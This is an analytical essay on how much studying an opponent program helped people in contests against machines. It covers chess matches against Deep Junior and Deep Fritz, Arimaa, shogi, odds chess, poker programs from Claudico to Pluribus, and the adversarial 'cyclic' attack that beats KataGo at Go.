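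The advantages were divided differently when Kasparov played the program Deep Junior in New York in January and February 2003. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) prints the full rules, which the two sides agreed only five days before the first game. Rule 14a gave Kasparov an executable copy of the program as it had played in its latest official competition or as it stood six months before the match, whichever was more recent. Rule 6i let the machine's team change the program however they wished between games. Kasparov could therefore study a version up to six months old, but any weakness he found in it might be fixed before or during the match.

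These rules did settle the question that had caused bitterness in the 1997 match. After each game the operator had to give the arbiter the log file and a copy of the program, so that officials could recreate any disputed move. The arbiter and a committee of experts kept the material confidential, and Kasparov never saw it. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov also drew a match against a version of Fritz later that year.

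Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in November and December 2006. The rules, given in ChessPro's *Kramnik*, allowed him more information than any earlier champion had in such a match. ChessBase had to deliver the final version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game, and after that could fix only bugs. The rules counted "obvious positional errors" as bugs, which left some room for argument. ChessBase had to tell Kramnik's team in writing about each fix and demonstrate its effect on a test position. The organisers agreed to try to find him a training computer similar to the one used in the match, and his team could copy the playing program from the tournament machine at any stage. After each game, his team received a printout of the program's analysis.

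The rules also let Kramnik see Fritz's opening book during play. As long as Fritz was playing from the book, a screen showed him every book move for the current position, with results from grandmaster games and the weight the program gave each move. He could see what Fritz was likely to play next and when it left the book. As in 2002, between games the Fritz team could add ten ply to the line just played and change the weights, but the arbiter entered the changes and afterwards tried to reproduce the opening on the copy that Kramnik's team held.

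FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Kramnik lost 2–4, with four draws and two losses. In one of the losses he overlooked checkmate on the next move, a mistake that studying the opponent would not have prevented. Between equal players, a given player wins both of two decisive games a quarter of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence that Fritz was stronger. It is better evidence that eight weeks with the exact program no longer gave a world champion a clear advantage. Kasparov dates the end of real competition between people and chess programs to 2005 or 2006.

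### Arimaa and shogi

Chess programs improved quickly over these years and each match had different rules, so the effect of access is hard to separate from the effect of stronger engines. Conditions were steadier in the Arimaa Challenge. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa after Deep Blue's victory as a game that people could learn easily and programs would play badly. Players use a chess set and make up to four steps in a turn, which gives roughly 17,000 possible turns in a typical position, compared with about 35 moves in chess. They also choose their own starting arrangement, so a program gains little from memorised openings.

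Syed offered $10,000 for the first program to beat strong human players in a formal match. The rules favoured the human side on information. The program had to run on cheap, fixed hardware, nobody could change it by hand during the match, and the human players could study its past games. All three conditions had been reversed in IBM's favour when Deep Blue played. People won every challenge from 2004 to 2014.

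In 2015 the Arimaa program Sharp, by David Wu, won 7–2 against a team of three players. Nine games allow only a rough estimate of its win rate. The 95% lower bound, calculated as for the records in the previous section, is about 45%, and an evenly matched program would win at least seven of nine games about 9% of the time. Still, the result is stronger evidence than Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov, because Sharp won by a wider margin and its opponents had access to its past games, whereas IBM had refused to give Kasparov Deep Blue's. Wu later wrote KataGo, and researchers exposed a weakness in it by training a second program against it. That is a harder test than preparation by strong human players, even when they have access to past games.

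The Denou-sen was a series of matches in Japan between programs and professional players of shogi, a relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In the 2013 team match, the professionals won one game, drew one and lost three. From 2014 the organisers ran all the programs on the same type of computer, barred changes to them in advance and let the professionals practise against them. The programs won 4–1 that year, and the professionals won 3–2 in 2015 under similar rules.

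Two of the three human wins in 2015 came directly from practice before the match. Takuya Nagase declined to promote a bishop, a legal choice that almost never makes sense because a promoted bishop can do everything an ordinary one can and more. The program Selene had no code to handle that move, so it left its king in check and forfeited the game. Nagase had found the fault while preparing.

In the final game Chikara Akutsu faced a program called AWAKE. Akutsu left a gap that led AWAKE to drop a bishop into enemy territory, where it would soon be trapped. An amateur had already beaten AWAKE with the same trick at a public event, so its developer, Ryoichi Kose, knew about the fault, but the freeze prevented him from fixing it. When AWAKE dropped the bishop, Kose resigned on its behalf after 21 moves. The game shows that a frozen program with one known fault can lose to a prepared opponent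 even if it otherwise plays well, but it shows almost nothing about whether AWAKE was better than Akutsu at shogi in general. The series ended in 2017, when the program Ponanza won 2–0 against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi.

| Contest | What the human side could study | What the machine side could change during the match | Result for the human side |
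|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | No official games since 1996 | The program, between games | Lost 2½–3½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | A copy of the program | Choice of prepared openings, plus up to ten ply of new moves | Drew 4–4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | A copy up to six months old | Anything, between games | Drew 3–3 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | The final version for eight weeks, and the opening book during play | Bug fixes, and the opening book within the 2002 limits | Lost 2–4 |
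| Arimaa Challenge, 2015 | The program's past games | Nothing by hand | Lost 2–7 |
| Denou-sen, 2015 | A copy to practise against | Nothing | Won 3–2 |

More access to the program before a match did not by itself lead to better human results. Kramnik had the most access in 2006, when he faced a stronger program, and did worse than he had in 2002. Access helped most when the program had a specific fault that its developers could not remove, as with AWAKE and Selene. It helped somewhat in 2002, when Fritz handled a whole class of positions badly, and much less when the program had no large weakness that a person could find in the time available.

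### Chess at unequal odds

Anyone can now download the strongest chess engines and practise against them without limit, which is more access than Kasparov asked IBM for. Strong players use these engines daily but still cannot beat them on equal terms. For people to have a chance of winning, the engine must now start without a piece, and the size of this handicap roughly measures the gap in strength.

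Most of the recent evidence comes from the bots based on Leela Chess Zero that Larry Kaufman runs on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that grandmasters from the world's top 50 won 9 games, drew 11 and lost 39 when they started with an extra rook. Most of these games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast-chess players in the world, lost a blitz match to the bot by 14–2 with an extra knight. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura then lost by 9½–4½ with an extra rook, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games.

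More time helps people considerably. On 29 November 2025, 19 players played the bots at the Jerusalem chess club, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prize money for wins and draws. In the 31 games where they had an extra rook, they won 5, drew 8 and lost 18. Their average rating was 2166, so the bot performed at about 2321, almost 600 points below its performance of 2909 against the world's top 50 at the faster speed. Kaufman estimates that at the slow speed, the bot would be evenly matched against an international master rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Both estimates rest on few games, especially the second, and many of the players were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength.

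Even with an extra rook, no one in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it with the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. The odds bots get these results partly because their developers have prepared them for human opponents. A standard engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a rook down, almost every move therefore looks equally lost, and it has little basis for choosing the moves that a person would find hard to answer. The odds bots use networks trained for particular handicaps and settings that allow for an opponent's mistakes.

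*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the earlier search method, the bots improved as they searched further, but only up to a point. Beyond that they began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. The new method limits how far the search refines its estimate of the opponent's best reply, and it raised the bots' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points. The machine side thus has knowledge of how people in general play, but not of any one player.

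The human side can study the bots too, since they are open to everyone and had played more than a million games by December 2025. In the queen-for-knight challenge that Jeffery Xiong won in 2026, players noticed that the bot would usually allow a draw by repetition when it was far behind, but draws alone could not win the prize, which required more wins than losses. Leela Chess Zero reports that the bot performed over a hundred points better at the faster time limits than at three minutes plus one second a move. Kaufman points out that part of that gap may come from practice, because most of the slower games came after players had gained experience in the faster ones. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is one player's account of learning the bot's opening replies by trial and error until an old gambit worked.

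Practice has not been enough for most players to win. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit, and only Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. The next best, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and the others did much worse.

Joel Benjamin, who had searched for Deep Blue's weaknesses in 1996 and 1997, played Leela's knight-odds bot in January 2025. Under the terms in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he had an extra knight in each of eight games and an hour per game, plus 30 seconds a move, while the bot replied almost instantly. In a forum thread from the last day of the match, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman gives the score before the final game as 4–3 to Benjamin.

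## Learning the opponent during the match: poker

A chess match against a program usually lasts six or eight games, so a champion has to do most of their learning about the program beforehand. Poker matches can run to 100,000 hands or more, which gives both sides time to study each other during the match.

### Hidden cards and the value of a habit

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is poker for two players. In each hand, one player puts in a small blind (50 chips in the matches below) and the other a big blind (100 chips), and each receives two private cards. The players bet in four rounds, the first before any shared cards appear and the others after three, four and five shared cards. A player can fold, call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to the chips they have left. If nobody folds, both show their cards and the better hand wins. The players swap blinds after each hand.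 Skill is usually measured in big blinds won per 100 hands, and all the win rates below use this measure.

A player's bets depend on cards that the opponent can't see, so betting habits reveal information about those cards. Suppose that in the last round the pot holds 100 chips and a program bets another 100, either with a very strong hand or as a bluff. The opponent's hand beats only the bluffs. Calling costs 100 chips and wins 200 if the program is bluffing, so it makes money on average if the program bluffs more than a third of the time. An opponent who knows that the program bluffs half the time gains an average of 50 chips by calling. One who knows that it bluffs a fifth of the time folds, avoiding an average loss of 40 chips. If the program bluffs exactly a third of the time, calling and folding are worth the same, and knowing the frequency doesn't help.

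A strategy near equilibrium keeps its bluffs nearly balanced, so an observer who records every hand finds little to exploit. It can still win, because real opponents make mistakes in such a complicated game. Poker players' habits are also slow to measure, because players normally see each other's cards only when nobody folds.

### Claudico, 2015

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands in April and May 2015 against four leading specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Ganzfried, who built the program with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). To reduce luck, the organisers used duplicate scoring, in which two professionals played the same deals from opposite sides. The professionals won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin significant at the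 90% level but not at 95%.

The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". That overstates the program's performance, because the best estimate was a large human advantage. The professionals had also been able to watch an earlier version of the program, Tartanian7, before the match.

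Claudico's main weakness came from how its developers had shrunk the game. No computer can solve the full game, so they solved a smaller one with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of the nearest sizes it knew. For a bet of x times the pot, lying between known sizes A and B, it used A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

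Suppose an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2. The nearest known sizes are no bet (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25). The formula gives 1/6, so one time in six Claudico responded as if the opponent had not bet.

These errors carried over into later decisions. In one hand Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in more than half its chips. It had rounded down a raise, so it looked up a strategy for having put in about 7,000 chips when it had actually put in close to 10,000. Claudico needed a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against the cards its opponent actually held.

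The professionals worked this out during the match. In *Humans Out-Play an AI at Texas Hold 'Em* (2015), Les recalls that Li began making bets between the sizes in Claudico's model of the game. Li won 529,033 of the team's 732,713 chips, although one player's 20,000 hands are too few to show that the unusual bets were the reason. Les also says that Claudico did not account for card removal, the way a player's own cards rule out some of the opponent's hands. If a player holds cards that Claudico would need for a strong hand, a huge bet from Claudico is more likely to be a bluff.

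### Libratus, 2017

Brown and Sandholm built a new program, Libratus, which played 120,000 hands against Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou over 20 days in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of each player. Their p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. They calculated the p-value as if the hands were independent, though they acknowledge that both sides adapted during the match.

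The professionals knew much more about Libratus than Kasparov had known about Deep Blue. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the university gave them data on the hands played, and they reviewed it together every night. All four faced the same program, so they could pool about 6,000 hands a day. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, add that the professionals could draw conclusions from how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus had to ignore their timing.

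The players did lack the display of running statistics on each opponent that online professionals normally use. McAulay said that they couldn't tell during play whether Libratus had really started folding less, and that waiting for the evening's data cost them a lot of money.

From the third betting round on, Libratus responded to an unusual bet by calculating a new response to the exact amount. In a small version of poker, this method cut exploitability (the most a perfect exploiter could win) from 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands with rounding to 11.9. In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded the bet, but to a much longer list of sizes.

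A third part of the program, the self-improver, extended that list overnight. It ranked the professionals' first-round bet sizes from that day by how often they used each one and how far it was from a size already on the list. It then chose three, about as many as the supercomputer could handle in 24 hours, and computed a near-equilibrium response to each. If the calculation had converged by morning, Libratus used the result from then on. Brown gave an example in an interview with Pempus (*Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*). If the professionals kept opening with a raise to 2.75 big blinds, which Libratus had been rounding to 3, the self-improver would compute a response to 2.75.

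### Who was learning whom

Some of the professionals suspected that Libratus was adapting to their individual styles. Sandholm and Brown say that it never used their cards, even when these were shown at the end of a hand. It used their bet sizes only to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill first, and the new responses were meant to work against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm describe one variant of the calculation as riskier and "even exploitative", because it assumed that the opponent would use the new bet size. Libratus used this variant only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

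The professionals tried to learn Libratus's habits, and Brown says they noticed that it responded badly to certain opening bet sizes, a weakness the developers had known about but underestimated. Brown thinks another weakness they thought they had found was noise. After the sixth day, when they had cut their deficit to about 50,000 chips, they decided to re-raise with nearly every hand because Libratus looked weak against one size of re-raise in their data, and they lost heavily. A false pattern would be unsurprising, since a group that checks a hundred betting situations will find about five that pass a 5% significance test by luck alone.

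Even when the professionals found a real weakness, they couldn't exploit it for long, because the more they used a bet size, the sooner the self-improver addressed it. In the later rounds Libratus also randomly varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next, which made its play harder to study.

The score is only loosely consistent with the idea that the repairs mattered. At 6,000 hands a day, Libratus won about 1.4 big blinds per 100 hands over the first six days and about 20 over the other fourteen. The difference is a little over two standard errors, but dividing the match after the sixth day exaggerates it, because that was the professionals' best point. The re-raising plan, bad luck and fatigue also contributed. Kim told Engadget that he had played very badly on one of the last days.

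So the match doesn't show how a frozen Libratus would have done against the same four players. Like Deep Junior in 2003, it could change between sessions, and its developers had a supercomputer for making those changes. Brown called the opening-size weakness "a fairly substantial hole", and the professionals could have kept exploiting it through all 120,000 hands if the program had been frozen.

The comparison with 2015 gives some idea of how much players gain by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. In tests before the match, Libratus beat Claudico by 10 to 12 big blinds per 100 hands, slightly more than the professionals' 9.16. Brown therefore expected Libratus to have only a small edge over the professionals, but it won by 14.7. His explanation is that much of the professionals' lead over Claudico had come from attacking its weaknesses, for example by raising when it had merely called the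 big blind, whereas Libratus beat Claudico without trying to exploit it. Libratus had few weaknesses the professionals could use, so they lost that part of their advantage.

This is probably right, but the evidence is limited. The gap between the expected and actual margins is about two standard errors after accounting for uncertainty in both matches, and two of the four professionals had changed. Ganzfried also reports that, according to the professionals' analysis, Claudico seemed to make money overall on the hands where it just called the big blind.

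A rival program, DeepStack, had played professionals online in late 2016. Like Libratus, it calculated its strategy during play using a similar method, but *DeepStack* (2017) points out that it did so at every decision, while Libratus did so only near the end of a hand. DeepStack won, but Brown and Sandholm note that its opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Specialists would have been better able to spot the kinds of error that led to Claudico's defeat.

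### Pluribus: fewer hands, fixed strategy

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019 in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the case for Pluribus rests on its results. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals drawn from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

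Pluribus never changed its strategy, and the professionals knew which player it was. Each professional also kept one alias throughout, so they could track one another's tendencies too. But they had much less chance to learn than the four who played Libratus. They played about 3,800 hands each on average, compared with 30,000 each in the 2017 Libratus match. The organisers also asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, which ruled out nightly meetings like those the Libratus players held.

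Ten thousand hands would normally give a very imprecise estimate of the win rate. The 2017 match needed twelve times as many to reach a standard error of 4. Pluribus's standard error is smaller because the researchers used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the score. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

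AIVAT starts from an estimate of how much each possible event is worth. Whenever a card falls, it replaces the luck of that card with the average over all the cards that could have fallen:

corrected result = actual result − estimated value of what happened + average estimated value of everything that could have happened

Suppose the next card has a one-in-five chance of putting Pluribus in a position worth an estimated 900 chips, and otherwise puts it in one worth an estimated −100. The average before the card is 0.2 × 900 − 0.8 × 100 = 100. If the good card comes and Pluribus goes on to win 1,000 chips, AIVAT records 1,000 − 900 + 100 = 200. If a bad card comes and Pluribus loses 150, it records −150 + 100 + 100 = 50. The corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they can't favour either side, though poor estimates remove less of the luck.

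AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, because the researchers know their probabilities. It also averages over all the hands Pluribus could have held, since its opponents couldn't see its cards and would have acted the same way against any of them. It can't correct for the human players' choices, because nobody knows their probabilities. For the same reason, Brown and Sandholm could not say which of the 13 professionals had done well.

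Without AIVAT, the standard error would have been about 7.5, and a win rate of 4.8 would have been easy to attribute to luck. With AIVAT, the one-tailed p-value is 0.028, which is good evidence that Pluribus was ahead. The size of its lead is very uncertain, since a two-sided 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7. In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

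The data are too thin to support Brown and Sandholm's further claim that the steady results over the 12 days suggest the professionals could not find weaknesses to exploit. The difference between the first and second halves of the experiment has a standard error of about 5, so Pluribus's whole advantage could have disappeared halfway through without showing up clearly. AIVAT makes the estimate from 10,000 hands as precise as one from about 90,000, but it did not help the professionals learn, because they still saw only the hands they played.

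### What a winning record misses

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a method called local best response to look for weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss. Their tester has the program's full strategy, which no human opponent had. At any point it can look up how likely the program is to make each move with each of the 1,326 possible private hands.

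The tester starts by treating all the hands that the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's moves, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would make that move with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This always gives the exact probability of each hidden hand. To choose its own move, the tester calculates the average winnings from folding, calling and a range of bets, assuming nobody bets again afterward. For each bet, it includes the chance that the program folds immediately. It then makes the move with the highest average winnings, or folds if none is above zero.

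This is a crude way to play because it looks only one move ahead. But it is a legal strategy, so a perfect exploiter would win at least as much. The tester did best when it only checked and called in the first two rounds and began using its information in the third.

| Program | Tester may only fold or call | Tester may also bet, from the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 506 |
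| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 330 |
| Program that never groups hands | −42 | 240 |

The figures are the tester's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses 75. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main computer competition of 2016, where less than 2.4 separated the top three. Slumbot lost about 1.2 to the winner but at least 376 to the tester. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four competition programs, although Slumbot had beaten it when they played each other.

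The first column helps to explain why. A tester that never bets can't confuse a program with unusual bet sizes, yet it still beat all four competition programs. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to the programs' practice of grouping similar hands and playing them identically. The fifth program avoids this but knows very few bet sizes, and it lost heavily when the tester used others. When the tester used only the sizes this program knew, the tester lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands, although a full best response would have won 9 per 100. A program can therefore do well against the tester and still be exploitable.

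The four professionals won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands from Claudico, which was built in much the same way as the competition programs. The tester won at least 35 times as much from each of those programs. Claudico was not in the test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even excellent players who adapt for two weeks win only a small part of what they could if they knew a program's full strategy.

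Developers can also improve a program's results with changes that make it easier to exploit. Brown and Sandholm found that Libratus's precomputed strategy lost to the previous best program by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, but won by 1.8 after they removed the moves it was least likely to make. Both results are within the margin of error. The researchers say this change generally helps against opponents that don't adapt, but makes a program more predictable. They left it out of the last two rounds when Libratus played the professionals.

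Brown guessed in 2017 that a perfect equilibrium player might beat Libratus by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands, or anywhere from 5 to 50. An opponent playing a best response to Libratus would win at least as much as the equilibrium player, and probably more.

### Language models at the table

Recent tests of language models at poker mostly measure how much the models lose to a program that plays near equilibrium. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best model tested, GPT-5.3, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to the program GTO Wizard. The models discuss the game fluently but, as in matching pennies, fail to choose each move at the right frequency. In *PokerSkill* (2026), human experts wrote detailed rules that narrow a model's choices to reasonable moves. With these rules, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude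 Opus 4.7 lost 8.7, roughly half of what they lost without them.

*PokerSkill* calls this expert-level play and notes that it beats Slumbot's result. That may be fair as a measure of average strength, but Slumbot's record shows that such a comparison is a poor guide to exploitability. A near-equilibrium opponent doesn't look for habits, so the models' losses to it are a lower bound on what a prepared opponent could win.

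Language models can sometimes exploit their opponents. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that they lost to an equilibrium-seeking program in two simpler forms of poker, but that some of the larger models matched or beat programs that don't aim for equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* describes a program trained specifically to exploit opponents, which won far more from those with fixed, hand-written habits while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies. Libratus and Pluribus made little or no attempt to exploit the professionals' habits. A program that could do so would also gain from a long match, and giving it the professionals' past hands could matter as much as giving the professionals its past hands.

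## Searching a program for weaknesses: Go from AlphaGo to KataGo

Poker professionals had to find a program's weaknesses by playing against it, and the four who faced Libratus found few they could use in 30,000 hands each. In Go, researchers trained a second program to search for weaknesses. It found a serious one in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which players had been using for practice and analysis for more than three years. The finding also affects how to interpret the matches in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat two of the world's best players.

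### Go in brief

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both points at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, and players usually leave it on the board until the end of the game.

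Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points that its stones occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus of several points for moving second. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, and nine of them give a very large head start.

### What AlphaGo's opponents knew

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London in October 2015. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when its paper on the program appeared in *Nature*. Six weeks later, AlphaGo began a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Lee could study only AlphaGo's games against Fan, while his own games from a twenty-year career were public.

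Those games were also out of date. DeepMind's ratings, reproduced by Wang and colleagues, were 3,144 Elo for the version that beat Fan and 3,739 for the version that played Lee. By the Elo formula, the newer version would score about 97% against the older one. Kasparov had a similar problem in 1997, when he knew only the version of Deep Blue from before its upgrade, but he had played that version himself.

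AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only game 4 to Lee. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models as chess evaluators, cites that game as a well-known case of a stronger system failing after an unexpected move. Five games are too few to tell whether Lee won it through learning or luck. Winning after three losses is consistent with learning, but he then lost game 5. The score also leaves AlphaGo's true win rate very uncertain, as the earlier calculation for four wins in five games showed.

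Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had far more to study. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version called AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against professionals, under an account name that did not identify it, and won them all. Ke had more than four months to study those games before he played the same version in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost 3–0. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the margin is a poor measure of how close he came to winning, because a program gains nothing by winning by more.

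Ke's result suggests that more game records would not have been enough for Lee to win. The evidence is weak, though, because the program had also improved by more than 1,100 Elo points, which DeepMind estimated was worth three handicap stones. Records also show only how a program answers sensible play. To find out what it would do in a position that never came up, an opponent needs a copy of the program, and DeepMind did not release one.

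The 60 online wins are much better evidence of average strength than either match. From them, we can be 95% confident that Master's true win rate against that group of professionals was above 95%. But none of those professionals had prepared to play Master.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

David Wu released KataGo in February 2019, and volunteers have since contributed computing power for further training. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo also searches ahead before each move. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions that the program examines.

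Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest well-tested network of mid-2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and that, with 512 visits a move, it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-rated human. Timbers and colleagues had already beaten their own version of AlphaZero with a trained exploiter, but that target's strength was less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that it could have been anywhere from a top-300 player to slightly better than the best human.

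The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they could not see its weights. Anyone who downloads a program has at least this much access. The attackers kept KataGo unchanged while they trained a new program against it.

The new program started from a random network that takes about a fiftieth as much computation to run as KataGo's. A random start helps because a program that begins as a good Go player tends to become a slightly better one and may never find odd weaknesses. The new program played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to copy KataGo.

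The researchers also changed the search. When an ordinary Go program searches, it picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks its own. The attacking program instead used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's moves. Its search could therefore find a move that works against KataGo even if any other opponent could easily answer it. The predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's own search.

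A program that loses every game learns very little, so the researchers arranged the opponents in order of difficulty. Wu has published networks from throughout KataGo's training. The attacking program began against an early, weak one and moved up whenever it won more than half its games, passing through ten networks before it reached the strongest. The researchers then raised KataGo's search in stages from one visit to 131,072, and the attacker had to win 75% of its games at nearly every stage. It played about a million games, compared with 57 million in KataGo's own training. Many of these games were slow because KataGo was searching deeply, so training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. After about half of that computing, the attacker was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

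The first attack they found exploited the scoring. The attacking program claimed one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where they were dead by human standards. KataGo, playing without search, passed as though it had won. The attacker then passed too and won under the computer scoring rules, which do not remove dead stones. On average, KataGo's network estimated a lead of 134 points after its last move, when it was about to lose by 86. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games, but the attack stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The attack also depended on the computer scoring rules, so it is weak evidence of a flaw in how KataGo plays Go.

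Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the new rule created another weakness, because in some corners whichever side moves first loses stones, so both sides should leave them alone. The repaired KataGo had to move, and another attacking program learned to set up such corners.

They then repeated the whole training against the repaired version and got a different attack, which also beats the unrepaired KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search, 97% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, and the 95% interval for the last is about 57% to 84%. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

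### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits a move. The attacking program opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% within ten moves. At move 20, the attacker started a small square group, which any good player would call dead, in one quarter of the board. It played most of its other stones near the edge and let KataGo take the centre.

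KataGo's stones around the dead group gradually joined up into a ring. At move 74, the attacker began to surround the ring from the outside, which took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might have found. After that, nothing could save it, and its capture turned a huge lead into a decisive loss. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

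According to Wu, the network judges a group's safety by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that this simple counting works in more than 99.9% of cases, which would mean that training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Rings also rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so the network gets few examples to learn from.

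The ring itself seems to be the cause. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu notes that KataGo often judges these positions correctly after an edit to the board breaks the ring, even if the rest of the tactical situation stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that a few parts of the network's 26th layer reacted very differently to the two.

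More search only partly protects KataGo. The team's Go expert identified KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose the right move in eight of those positions. However, the attacker that trained against deeper search also set traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games where it used little search, and 8.4 moves before in games where it used ten million visits. In five positions from games it lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

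### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacking program's games and then used it without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo not affiliated with the team. The 95% lower bound on his win rate is 72%. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent, and he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits a move. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

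The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had once beaten four leading professionals 20–0. An experienced player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* thought the attacking program had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring. People who understood the idea could adapt it to a new opponent, so a person who knows about the weakness can threaten more programs than the attacking program that found it.

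Against people, the attacking program plays like a beginner. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS and reached about 17 kyu, a low beginner's rank. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted that people would respond as KataGo does, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it much.

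These results make access to a program look less valuable than the chess matches suggested. Anyone could run KataGo without limit from 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program did. Kramnik's weeks with a copy of Fritz helped him because he could recognise the kind of position that Fritz handled badly, whereas no strong Go player would think of offering KataGo a dead group to surround. But once a machine had found the idea, a person could learn it from game records alone.

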